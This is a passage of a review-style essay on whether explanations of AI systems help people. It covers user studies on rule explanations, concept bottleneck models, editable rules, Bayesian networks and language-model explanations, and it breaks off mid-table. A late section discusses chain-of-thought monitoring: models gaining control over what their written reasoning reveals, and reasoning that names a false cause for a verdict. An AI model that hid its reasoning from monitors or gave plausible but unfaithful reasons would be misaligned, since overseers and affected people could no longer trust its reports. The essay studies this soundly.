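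The explanations may have changed how people sorted. Ai and colleagues compared each person's weighings with 24 sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number using something like quicksort, which divides a row into lighter and heavier fruit, rose from seven in training to 13 in the test. Their quicksort-like answers were also more accurate than their other answers. However, people who learned sorting first and saw no explanations also changed strategy. In the test, 18 of these 19 people used insertion sort, a simple method that puts each fruit into its place, up from seven in training. Their insertion sort answers were also more accurate than their others. This makes it hard to credit the explanations with the improvement.

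### Explanations written by language models

In the game and fruit studies, researchers turned rules into sentences using handmade templates, which require expert work for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write the sentences instead.

Participants had to find the one faulty part, or gate, that kept a light bulb in a circuit from working. They could feed power in at a test point and see whether the bulb came on, which would narrow down the location of the fault. The best first test splits the suspects as evenly as possible. If p is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the test provides this much information, in bits:

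H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, a two-six split provides 0.81 bits, and a one-seven split provides 0.54 bits. Participants' scores depended on this value, and they got full marks for choosing the best test available.

An inductive logic programming (ILP) system learned the strategy from examples. Two language models specialised in code then described the learned rules in English, a third model combined the descriptions, and three models rated the results. People chose the final texts from the top-rated quarter, checking them for technical errors.

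The analysis covered 144 online participants. Forty learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read explanations written by experts. They then chose tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, all of which reward the same strategy. In the analyses the researchers had specified in advance, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

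The researchers then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those with expert-written explanations chose better circuit tests than those with no explanation (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons) and those with the language models' version (p = 0.038). This result is a reason to run another trial, but it is too weak to rely on. The advantage appeared only after the main analysis had failed, in groups that averaged fewer than 20 people, and a single question is a crude way to identify strong learners. The researchers also tried splitting people by reading time and looking only at difficult questions, which gave them more chances to find a difference by luck.

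Judging from the texts, the expert version might work better because it is shorter and simpler. It explains how to choose a test in three sentences, which tell the reader to work out the two group sizes for every test and pick the one whose smaller group is largest. Although this method can be described in one sentence, the language models' version has the reader learn four named strategies, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder", followed by a five-step procedure and a list of reasons why it works.

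The language models used as judges gave the longer style higher ratings, even above the handmade templates from the game and fruit experiments. Two of the three judges also gave favourable scores to an explanation whose method fails in many circuits. Ai and colleagues conclude that these ratings do not predict what people learn.

One of the texts that participants read also appears to contain a mistake. It sorts gates by where they get their power, when it should sort them by where they send it. Both methods give the same result when the gates form a single line, but they can differ when a separate branch must also deliver power for the bulb to light. If the bulb comes on when someone feeds power in elsewhere, that branch must be working, but the text would list its gates as possibly faulty. This error, rather than the explanations' length, may therefore account for some of their failure.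 The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations.

### Leaving out what makes no difference

Another way to save readers effort is to simplify the rules before explaining them. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) compares two ways to do this. In one example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or mud.

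If every flower in question has spiky leaves, the explanation can leave out the leaves, because they never change the answer. If growing in water and growing in mud always lead to the same answer, the explanation can combine them as "water or mud". Saribatur and colleagues call the first simplification removal and the second clustering.

The 99 online participants studied invented rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each, they saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. One group received full explanations, and the other three received explanations simplified by clustering, removal or both. The difference in accuracy among the four groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw clustered explanations, with or without removal, were more accurate than those who saw full ones. The group with both simplifications also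 answered significantly faster than those with full explanations or clustering alone. Removal alone had no clear effect on accuracy.

The result for accuracy is fragile and weaker than the result for speed. Random assignment produced groups of 19, 19, 15 and 44 people, so every comparison includes a group of fewer than 20. Four groups also allow six comparisons, and a strict correction for that many would require p to be below about 0.008. The two differences in accuracy have p-values of 0.009 and 0.016, so neither would meet that threshold.

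Saribatur and colleagues also found no significant difference between versions in participants' confidence or in how useful participants thought the explanations were, so their opinions would not have shown which version worked better. Because everyone received some kind of explanation, the experiment can't show that any version was better than no explanation.

Removing conditions also has a risk that this experiment could not detect, because the simplified rules were correct for every case in it. Someone who learns the shortened flower rule will wrongly expect a flower with smooth leaves to have a scent. Similarly, a company that tests its email filter only on messages from outside might leave the condition "comes from outside the company" out of the explanation. An employee could then expect the filter to stop a fraudulent message from a colleague's hacked account, when it lets all internal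 mail through.

### When an explanation is worth the effort

Together, the experiments suggest that an explanation helps when using it takes less effort than solving the task unaided. That effort has to include learning and remembering the rule, because otherwise the three-move strategy should have helped, and it did not. The chemistry rule is the clearest success because almost nobody could find it alone, but applying it took only a few steps.

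An employee therefore gains little from an email filter's rule about messages she already recognises as fraud. But the small supplier could study her invoices for weeks without finding out why the filter puts them in the fraud folder, so a two-line reason would be worth reading, though a list of 200 rules probably would not.

So far, the condition explains past results better than it predicts new ones. Researchers fitted it to most of these experiments afterwards. A small experiment can easily seem to confirm its clearest advance prediction, that explanations of merging would not help. Effort also depends on the reader, so a designer can't calculate it from the rule alone.

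### Rules that did not come from a neural network

ILP programs learned most of the rules behind these explanations directly in symbols, and Saribatur and colleagues supplied theirs. Language models worded some of the explanations, but none of the rules came from a large neural network. The programs received named facts, such as who is whose father or which squares are empty. No network had to recognise anything in an image or a text, so none could give those names the wrong meaning. Each task also had an exact rule short enough to write down.

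A network that sorts emails may not follow any such rule. When Padalkar and colleagues extracted rules from a network that recognised ten kinds of room, the rules disagreed with the network about half the time. So the experiments with ILP tested explanations under unusually good conditions, and the benefits were still inconsistent. But large networks may learn things that people could hardly discover on their own, and a short, accurate explanation of one could be very valuable, though these experiments can't show whether anyone can produce it.

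The measure also must change before it can test the claim about neural networks, because it scores people's answers against the right answers to the task. With an exact rule, learning the task is the same as learning what the system does, but the two differ when the system makes mistakes. Suppose the email filter stops every message with a certain harmless footer. A misleading explanation that mentions only real signs of fraud could make employees better at sorting emails, and so have a positive explanatory effect, while hiding the fault. A faithful explanation that mentions the footer might have a negative explanatory effect if employees copied the filter's mistake. To find out whether employees understand the filter, experimenters would have to score their predictions of the filter's verdicts against its actual verdicts, including the wrong ones.

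## Whether seeing and correcting concepts helps people use a model

Concept bottleneck models are neural networks that compute their answers from named concepts. Experiments with them therefore test the claim about symbols more directly than experiments with rules that no network produced. Koh and colleagues showed that correcting concepts can reduce the models' errors, but a computer made the corrections using the true concept labels. People make mistakes and are often unsure whether a concept is present. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins and Raman (2023) found weaknesses in how these models handle uncertain corrections, though training on uncertain labels may help.

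### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with a total of 705 people from the UK. In one, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of birds into two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items with one of four levels of help:

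- no AI
- the model's answer alone
- the answer and six concepts, coloured blue if the model had detected them and grey if not
- the same display, but with concepts that people could switch on or off to see whether the answer changed

The email concepts included "time pressure" as a sign of fraud and "reply request" as a sign of a legitimate message. The sparrow concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". The model was wrong about two of each person's ten items. Participants did not learn during the experiment whether their answers were right.

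| Help | Emails sorted correctly | Sparrows sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Answer alone | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from having any AI advice. With emails, seeing only the model's answer raised scores by five percentage points, and adding concepts raised them by another two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With sparrows, the answer alone added six points and the concepts three or four more. Only the groups with concepts did significantly better on sparrows than people without AI, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the answer. Someone who copied the model every time would have scored 80%, so even the best groups did only about three points better than the model alone.

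These null results make a dramatic benefit from concepts unlikely, but with only about 90 people in each group, they don't rule out a useful one. For fixed concepts compared with the answer alone, the published estimates are compatible with anything from about one point worse to six points better on emails, and from about two points worse to nine points better on sparrows.

Uneven exclusions may also have made concepts look less helpful than they are. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 participants in the sparrow experiment, nearly all for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 had no AI, 38 saw only the answer and 28 saw concepts. The people who remained in the groups without concepts were therefore probably more careful than average.

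### Catching the model's mistakes

Concepts might help most when the model is wrong, because a person who sees a wrongly detected concept has a reason to doubt the answer. The email experiment offers some support for this. On emails the model misclassified, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. Since only two emails in ten were misclassified, this 13-point advantage added less than three points to the overall score.

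The result is fragile, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons, and it rests on six misclassified emails. People who could change the concepts did not do significantly better on these emails than people who saw the answer alone. The concepts seem to have protected people from bad advice, but people with fixed concepts did only about as well on these emails as people without any AI.

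This protection did not appear in the sparrow experiment. People who saw fixed concepts were right about roughly half of the photographs that the model misclassified, much like people who saw the answer alone. On photographs that the model classified correctly, they scored 90%, compared with 85% for people who saw the answer alone and 74% for people without AI. The five-point difference between the two AI groups was not significant either.

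The instructions make the results harder to interpret. Everyone in the sparrow experiment saw three example photographs of each species, but only the groups with concepts received a list of six features and the species each one indicates. They could use this list as a field guide while ignoring what the model had detected. The email groups with concepts got a similar list of signs of fraud and legitimacy.

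Some of the benefit may therefore have come from learning what a Savannah sparrow looks like, which a printed card could teach just as well. To measure this, the experiment would need another group given the list and the model's answer but no detected concepts. If that group did equally well, named concepts would still help teach people about birds, but the experiment would not show that people understood the network.

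### Who corrects concepts, and whether it helps

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows), although the instructions asked them to adjust any they disagreed with. The others mostly used the feature as intended. Across the whole group, people changed 22% of the wrong concept values and 9% of the correct ones in emails, compared with 33% and 5% with sparrows.

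People judged emails no better when they had changed a concept (82% right) than when they hadn't (83%). With sparrows, they were right 88% of the time when they had changed a concept and 79% when they hadn't. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed anything, the rest of the sparrow group scored 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people shown only the answer (p = 0.049). The researchers concluded that active use is important for getting the full benefit of concepts.

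That comparison is unfair because it excludes the least active third of one group and nobody from the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains everything, since the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. Still, the exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer with emails from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people without AI, compared with a rise from 1.98 to 2.69 times with sparrows. Greater motivation among the remaining people might account for much of both increases.

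Another result is harder to explain by motivation alone. Among people who changed at least one concept during the sparrow experiment, the odds of a correct answer were 2.9 times as high on photographs where they made a change as on the others. But people chose where to make changes, and may have made them mainly when the bird's features were easy to judge. Researchers could check this by allowing changes only on randomly chosen photographs.

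Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are objective and easy to identify, and when people interact with the model. The first two conditions fit the contrast between the experiments. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails. Employees can't make much use of a concept like "operational tone" if even the researchers disagree about where it occurs. However, the experiments differed in both task difficulty and concept clarity, so they can't show which mattered more.

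The materials were also unusually favourable. The researchers removed the senders' addresses from the emails to make participants rely on the concepts, since a suspicious address would have been a strong clue that the model didn't use. Employees reading real email could check the address, so they might gain less from the concepts. For the birds, the researchers picked two of 200 species and six of 112 attributes, and kept only photographs that showed every relevant body part. A birdwatcher's photographs of an unknown bird would rarely show them all.

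### When the concepts are wrong

Bogani and colleagues changed the names of concepts to make them easier to understand, but some of the names shown to participants did not match what the network had learned to detect. "Crested head" came from a detector trained on the label "brown crown", which describes a colour. Participants were instructed to look for a small tuft of raised feathers, which the network had not been trained to find. "Warm-coloured eyebrow" came from a detector trained on the colour of the nape, the back of the neck.

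The model's accurate classifications also made its poor concept detection easy to miss. In a test on 1,000 emails, it classified about 92% correctly but detected only about 7% of the requests to open an attachment. The other five concepts were usually enough to classify an email correctly. An employee who relied on the attachment box as a warning would have missed most of the dangerous attachments.

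Bogani and colleagues also examined whether concept errors make people distrust correct answers. They counted the wrong concepts shown with each sparrow photograph that the model had classified correctly. When the concepts were fixed, each additional error lowered the estimated odds of a person accepting the correct answer by 28%, though this decline was not significant by itself. When the concepts could be changed, errors did not lower the odds. The difference between these two effects was barely significant (p = 0.042). No photograph in this analysis had more than two wrong concepts, so more errors might have a stronger effect.

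This problem would affect careful readers most. Suppose the email filter correctly stops a fraudulent message but wrongly reports that the message contains an attachment request. An employee who notices the error might let the message through. If she could switch off that concept and see that the filter's answer stayed the same, she would have a reason to keep following the answer.

Seeing concepts did not significantly change people's overall trust in the model in either experiment. But on one of the eight questions, people who changed concepts agreed less than people who saw only the answer that the system could do better than a human novice. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 3.5 instead of 4 with emails and 4 instead of 5 with sparrows. The model did do better on average. It was correct on about 80% of these items, while people without AI were correct on about 76% of the emails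 and 73% of the sparrows. If looking closely at the concepts caused the lower ratings, it made people underestimate the model.

### Blackjack players and doctors

In an earlier study, people followed a model more when they could see its concepts, but the evidence that they made better decisions was weak. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. From a picture of the cards, the model detected concepts such as the total value of the player's hand, then suggested a move. In tests, one version of the model chose the best move 99% of the time, and a deliberately weakened version 81%.

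Eight groups of 13 people used the model, four with an accurate version and four with a weakened one. For each version, one group saw only the suggested move, another also saw the concepts, a third could change the concepts, and a fourth could change them and saw a heatmap. Showing the concepts significantly increased agreement with the model. It also raised the share of good moves from 85% to 91% with the accurate version and from 78% to 81% with the weakened one.

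Furby and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 for this improvement in accuracy, but they used a one-sided test, which only detects a difference in the expected direction. A standard two-sided test would give about 0.08. They themselves say that closer agreement did not significantly increase accuracy.

Of the 52 people who could change concepts, 23 did. People agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they had changed a concept and 77% of the others, but those who made changes did not play significantly better. Only 29 of the 243 changes altered the suggested move. The changes often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's suggestions, perhaps because the model weighted the concepts differently from the way people did.

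One result hints that corrections help when the model has more to correct. Among people who could change concepts but had no heatmap, those using the weakened model chose good moves 84% of the time if they made changes and 76% if they made none. With the accurate model, those who made changes did worse than those who made none (84% compared with 87%). Each comparison splits a single group of 13 people, so both are weak evidence.

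The interface may have made corrections harder than necessary. As Bogani and colleagues point out, players had to use sliders to change concepts that are either true or false. It isn't clear what setting "the dealer's card is worth 10" to 0.6 would mean.

Furby and colleagues also tested 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs of skin, seven of which the model had classified correctly. The doctors agreed with the model's first answer 82% of the time when they left the concepts alone and 66% of the time when they changed one. Furby and colleagues considered the lower figure a sign of better-calibrated trust because it was closer to the model's accuracy of 70%.

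But a doctor can agree with a model as often as it is right and still rely on it at the wrong times. Suppose a model choosing between two possible answers is right about 70 photographs in 100, and a doctor agrees with it on 70. She gets all 100 right if she agrees exactly when the model is right, but only 40 if she agrees with all 30 wrong answers and 40 of the correct ones. In the experiment, doctors who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. No group worked without concepts, so the study can't show whether seeing them helped.

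Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in a larger study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Each doctor decided whether 16 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, at first seeing only an AI diagnosis. Later they judged the same images with an explanation that named medical features and marked where they were. Average accuracy, giving equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 doctors, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

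The explanations always came second, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again. The researchers trained the AI's additional output layer for diagnosis partly on images without labelled features, so the named features may not have fully determined its diagnoses. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations of this type made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system than ordinary AI advice did. Dermatologists already know what the named features mean for a diagnosis, so these results are weak evidence about whether patients would benefit.

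People without technical training can make useful corrections when they know what a concept's value should be. Furby and colleagues cite a study of a document recommender in which people edited the concepts describing their interests, and the accuracy of the recommendations improved by 20 to 47%. They also cite a study in which people looked at images and chose misleading concepts to remove from a model, which worked better than removing concepts at random. The recommender is an especially favourable case because readers know their own interests better than anyone else does, while a patient correcting "bone spur" on an x-ray doesn't have that advantage.

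### How many concepts people can use

Bogani and colleagues limited their experiments to six concepts, which all fitted on one screen. They did so partly because of the findings of *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested explanations of a network that recognises scenes. One of the paper's examples explains the answer "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, in which "bed" adds 4.2 points, "sky" adds 1.3 and "coffee table" subtracts 1.5.

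The study's participants were 125 online workers, most of whom had limited knowledge of machine learning. They all had to work out which of four scenes the network had chosen for each picture. Some saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were in the picture, and software used their choices to calculate a score for each scene. Others saw example pictures for each scene instead.

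| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Network's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 seconds | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 seconds | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 seconds | 64% |
| Example pictures | – | 12 seconds | 60% |

For the three concept groups, a person's prediction was taken to be the scene that scored highest given the concepts they had ticked. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the correct concepts led to the network's answer, so ticking the concepts perfectly would have given 100% correct predictions. People lost about 35 points because they overlooked concepts or ticked the wrong ones. The computer's corrections in Koh and colleagues' experiments had no such errors, so those results probably overstate what people could achieve.

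The concepts had little or no advantage over example pictures, and they took longer to use. Scores varied so much between people that a five-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance. The test was also artificial in that people had to judge every concept. An employee using an email filter could look at two or three suspicious concepts and ignore the rest.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to choose between simple explanations and longer ones that matched the network more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. They recommend a limit of 32 concepts. That limit reflects stated preferences and may be too high, since recognition dropped by 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts.

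Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts. If people spent as long on each one as they did with the 32-concept explanations, checking one photograph would take more than two and a half minutes. A designer could show only the concepts that mattered most for each answer, but software would then have to choose them, and the user might never see the one that was wrong.

Six concepts can separate two species of sparrow, but not 200 species of bird. It is still unclear whether people can use concepts when a model must choose among many answers, which Bogani and colleagues list as a limitation. People would probably know less about such a task and have more to gain from help, but they would also have more concepts to check.

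The concepts in an explanation can also depend on the pictures used to produce it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network with two collections of labelled pictures. For "hockey arena", one collection produced "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard", while the other produced "plaything" and "road". These explanations were surrogates fitted to an existing network, so the finding doesn't apply directly to bottleneck models, whose answers depend on their concepts. But a reader who sees only "ice rink" or only "road" can't tell whether the explanation comes from a surrogate or a bottleneck model.

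### Letting people rewrite the rules

Changing a concept corrects one answer, but people could have more control if they could also change the rules that turn named inputs into answers. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Editable XAI* with 43 students at a university, aged 19 to 30, whose subjects ranged from psychology to computing.

A small neural network predicted people's income, house prices or heart disease from four or five named inputs such as age and education. The software displayed an approximation of the network as a decision tree, which gave the same answer as the network in about 97% of cases. One group could only read the tree. Another could rewrite it, and the software turned their rules into an equivalent neural network. A third group could also ask an AI to improve their rules by adjusting the cut-off values or rearranging the tree. Participants then predicted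 the network's answers in new cases, first without seeing the rules and then with the rules in front of them:

| Task | Read the rules | Wrote the rules | Wrote the rules with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 67%, then 77% | 81%, then 88% | 81%, then 92% |
| House prices | 62%, then 62% | 83%, then 90% | 81%, then 88% |
| Heart disease | 61%, then 74% | 89%, then 93% | 84%, then 94% |

People who wrote rules were much better at predicting what the network would do, even when they couldn't see the rules. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, the tendency to remember things better after producing them oneself. One participant said she knew the rule well because she had created it.

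However, the groups were predicting different networks. Chen and colleagues had taught everyone a guideline for each task and deliberately trained the original network on data that followed a different pattern. People who could only read the tree had to predict a network that contradicted what they had just learned. The others could change the network to match the guideline or their own beliefs, which made it easier to predict. Researchers could separate the effect of editing the rules from the effect of having more predictable rules by giving each participant's finished rules to another person who only reads them.

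Participants who could only read the short tree predicted the network's output correctly just 62 to 77% of the time, although following the tree exactly would have matched the network nearly every time. Some may have ignored rules that seemed wrong. One complained that having more bedrooms led to a low price "when logically it should be high". Seeing the tree did improve accuracy, by about 10 points for income and 14 for heart disease.

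Rewriting the rules also lowered the network's accuracy on data like its original training data, from 79% to 60%, or to 70% when people had AI help. On data that followed the guideline, rewriting raised accuracy from about 50% to 71%, or to 76% with AI help. AI help also cut the average editing time from about seven minutes to just over three.

Such edits improve a model when the person making them is right about the task and the model is wrong. An employee who adds fraudsters' latest trick to the email filter's rules may make the filter better, but she will make it worse if she deletes a rule that seems odd to her but was catching real fraud. She could predict the filter's decisions very accurately in either case.

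## Plain-language explanations as an alternative to symbols

One objection to symbolic components is that, to help people without technical training, engineers should build systems that explain their decisions in words instead of using rules or lists of concepts. An employee could then ask an email filter why it stopped a message. Language models already answer such questions in ordinary sentences, and they can answer follow-up questions too.

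How good this idea is depends on where the words come from. Suppose the employee reads, "The filter stopped this email because it asks for a password." That sentence could have three sources:

- A program looked up the rule that stopped the email and put it into words.
- The language model that sorted the email wrote down its own reason.
- A second model translated the network's internal activity into text.

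The employee sees the same sentence each time and can't tell how closely it follows the computation.

### Putting a symbolic model into sentences

Researchers have tested the first approach on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of named variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, reprint a well-known small one about lung cancer. Its tables imply that about 1.2% of patients have cancer, and that an x-ray comes back positive for 90% of those patients and 20% of the others. After a positive x-ray, the probability of cancer is therefore

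0.9 × 0.012 / (0.9 × 0.012 + 0.2 × 0.988) ≈ 0.05

A program can fill in a template to report this step: "The positive x-ray increases the probability of lung cancer." The sentence is faithful because it describes the calculation that produced the 5%. But the program also has to describe the size of the increase. It could defensibly use "greatly", because the probability has more than quadrupled, or "slightly", because it has risen by only about four percentage points. A patient would react very differently to these two words.

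Babakov and colleagues showed explanations of this kind to 124 people. Most had little experience with Bayesian networks, though finance and computing were among the most common occupations. After an introduction and a short quiz, each person saw a prediction about a car accident. In one version, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment had cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated the prediction on its own, then read an explanation and rated the explanation.

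Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues concluded that explanations significantly improved understanding, but they measured only self-reported understanding. Participants also rated different statements before and after the explanation, so the ratings can't be compared directly. Nobody had to decide whether the prediction was right, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

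Only the quiz was scored, and participants took it before they saw the explanations. About 65% could pick out an example of a variable in the network, and about 85% knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of the arrows, which are good results for the introduction. Babakov and colleagues then excluded the 25 people who got fewer than four of the five quiz questions right, along with a few others, and analysed the remaining 88. The ratings therefore leave out the people who probably found the explanations hardest.

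The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Several participants noticed that the words and the numbers seemed to disagree. In one case, the text ended with the conclusion that the evidence "weakly raises" the likelihood of severe damage, but the display next to it showed that likelihood more than quadrupling. Both were correct, because the text followed one chain of reasoning and the display showed the combined effect of all the evidence. Readers could spot the discrepancy only because they had the numbers as well as the text.

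### What people could do after reading

In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested understanding directly by asking 124 participants, most of them graduates, questions about two small networks. One concerned Dermascare, an invented skin condition that might come from visiting a certain beach or using a certain sunscreen. A quarter saw only the network diagram. The others also got a written explanation, a coloured and animated diagram, or both.

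Explanations raised scores by 21 to 51 percentage points on three types of question: how much an observation changed the probability of the condition, by which route it did so, and how one observation altered the effect of another.

However, people could read many of the answers almost directly off the text. One question was how strongly sunscreen use raised the probability of Dermascare by way of the beach, and the written explanation contained the answer, "greatly increases". The group without explanations also couldn't see the probability tables or try out other observations, as they could in ordinary Bayesian network software. So the experiment partly compared people who had the answers in front of them with people who had no good way to find them.

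Other questions required one more step, such as working out how learning that the patient had also eaten an ice cream sold at the beach would change the probability of Dermascare. The explanation described how the beach affected the disease but didn't mention the ice cream. None of the three kinds of explanation significantly improved scores on these questions. With only three such questions, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but any benefit was clearly smaller than on the questions about routes.

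This last type is the closest to a test of prediction, and it is the type that matters to the small supplier whose invoices go to the fraud folder. She may understand why the system flagged her last invoice and still not know whether the next one will get through.

Nyberg and colleagues think more training might help, but their participants had already taken two tutorials. Another 55 people had dropped out, run out of time or failed the first tutorial. The median session lasted 54 minutes, longer than most people will spend on an explanation of an email filter.

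### What fluent wording adds

To test whether plain language is better than symbols, experimenters have to present the same content in different forms, not compare an explanation with no explanation. Siu and colleagues varied only the form in the capture-the-flag experiment. People liked English text best but checked the rules no more accurately with it than with formulas or decision trees.

*Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning* (Forrest, Sripada and colleagues, 2018) found something similar with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple surrogate to a model's behaviour around a single case. People rated LIME's explanations more highly when software had turned them into sentences, but the results on comprehension tests were less clear. Nyberg and colleagues' written and animated explanations also contained almost the same information, and neither was reliably better.

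There is decent evidence that people prefer explanations in sentences, but little that sentences help them understand more. This matters because sentences can also persuade. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, empty explanations satisfied people as much as useful ones, and in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, the conversational assistant led people to rely too much on the AI.

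Neither experiment isolated fluency as the cause, but language models make the risk greater than it was with older systems. MYCIN could only display rules it contained, whereas a language model can justify a wrong verdict as fluently as a correct one, so the fluency doesn't help an employee tell them apart.

### A language model's account of its own reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model produces text one token at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. For example, if the model writes "the address does not match" before giving its verdict, those words can affect the verdict.

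But the network also computes inside its layers, and none of that appears in the text. The filter might write two sentences about the address even though the harmless footer had already determined its verdict. The connection is even weaker if the employee asks for a reason after the verdict, because that reason can't have influenced the decision and nothing forces the model to base it on the computation that did.

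Most of the recent research on models' written reasoning is about monitorability, which is whether someone reading the reasoning could catch the model misbehaving. This is a narrower property than faithfulness, because an explanation can reveal misbehaviour while leaving out most of the computation. The reader is often another AI model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes having one language model review the actions and reasoning of another as common practice. If the reviewing model catches misbehaviour, that doesn't show that an office worker would understand the same text.

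Early results on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading companies and institutes, called this opportunity "new and fragile".

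The fragility now looks real. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning reveals. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some later stages of training can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI's researchers call these two measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

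Developers may be able to counteract this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra round of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. Suppose a filter stops half of all emails, so that a reader who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about each verdict. If the written reasoning lets the reader guess the verdict correctly 90% of the time, whether the filter stopped the email or not, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

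The training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in other models too. This is useful, but informative reasoning isn't necessarily faithful. For example, if a model writes "The sender's address is suspicious, so I will stop this email", a reader can predict the verdict perfectly even if the real cause was the footer.

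An employee who is told that a filter blocked an email because of a suspicious address can test this explanation without seeing inside the model. She can replace the address with a familiar one and submit the email again. If the filter still blocks it, the address wasn't the only reason, though it may have been enough by itself. If the email gets through, the address probably mattered. This test takes some patience and works only for people who can rerun the filter, which the supplier who sent the email can't do.

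### Translating a network's activity into text

The third source of explanations is a translator, usually another language model, that receives the values inside the network and describes in ordinary language what they seem to represent. The translator doesn't rely on the model's own account, so it could mention the footer if the filter's network has registered it, even though the filter wrote only about the address.

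The translator has the advantage of working from the computation itself. But it is also a neural network trained to produce text, and it can leave things out or fill gaps with whatever usually fits. If most fraudulent emails have suspicious addresses, the translator might mention an address because that is a good guess about any fraudulent email, not because it found one in the activity. Researchers can test for this by changing the activity and checking whether the translation changes too. They can also try the translator on a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues showed that other methods give plausible explanations of such networks, and a translator that does the same can't be trusted.

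In Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic reported that tools of this kind were becoming the basis of monitors it runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A tool can be good enough for monitoring but not for explaining decisions to the public. Suppose a plain-language translation gives the true reason for a decision 60 times in 100 and a plausible false one the other 40 times. An investigator who used it to decide where to look, and then verified what she found, could catch many problems she would otherwise miss. But if a company pasted the same translations into letters to suppliers, 40 suppliers in 100 would get a false reason and have no way of knowing it.

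### A record for the content and a model for the wording

One compromise is to have a symbolic component provide the facts and a language model phrase them. The supplier would get readable sentences, and the company would have a record to check them against. Nyberg and colleagues see language models as a natural next step for their explanations, but warn that developers would have to validate the wording so that it doesn't misrepresent the network's inferences.

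Suppose the company's system records three items for an invoice: the sender is known, the bank account is new, and the amount is normal. A rule sends invoices with a new account to the fraud folder. The language model then writes to the supplier, "We set your invoice aside because it gives a new bank account and the amount is unusually high." The second reason isn't in the record, and there are several other places where something could go wrong:

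| Where the error enters | Example | Whether the supplier could notice |
|---|---|---|
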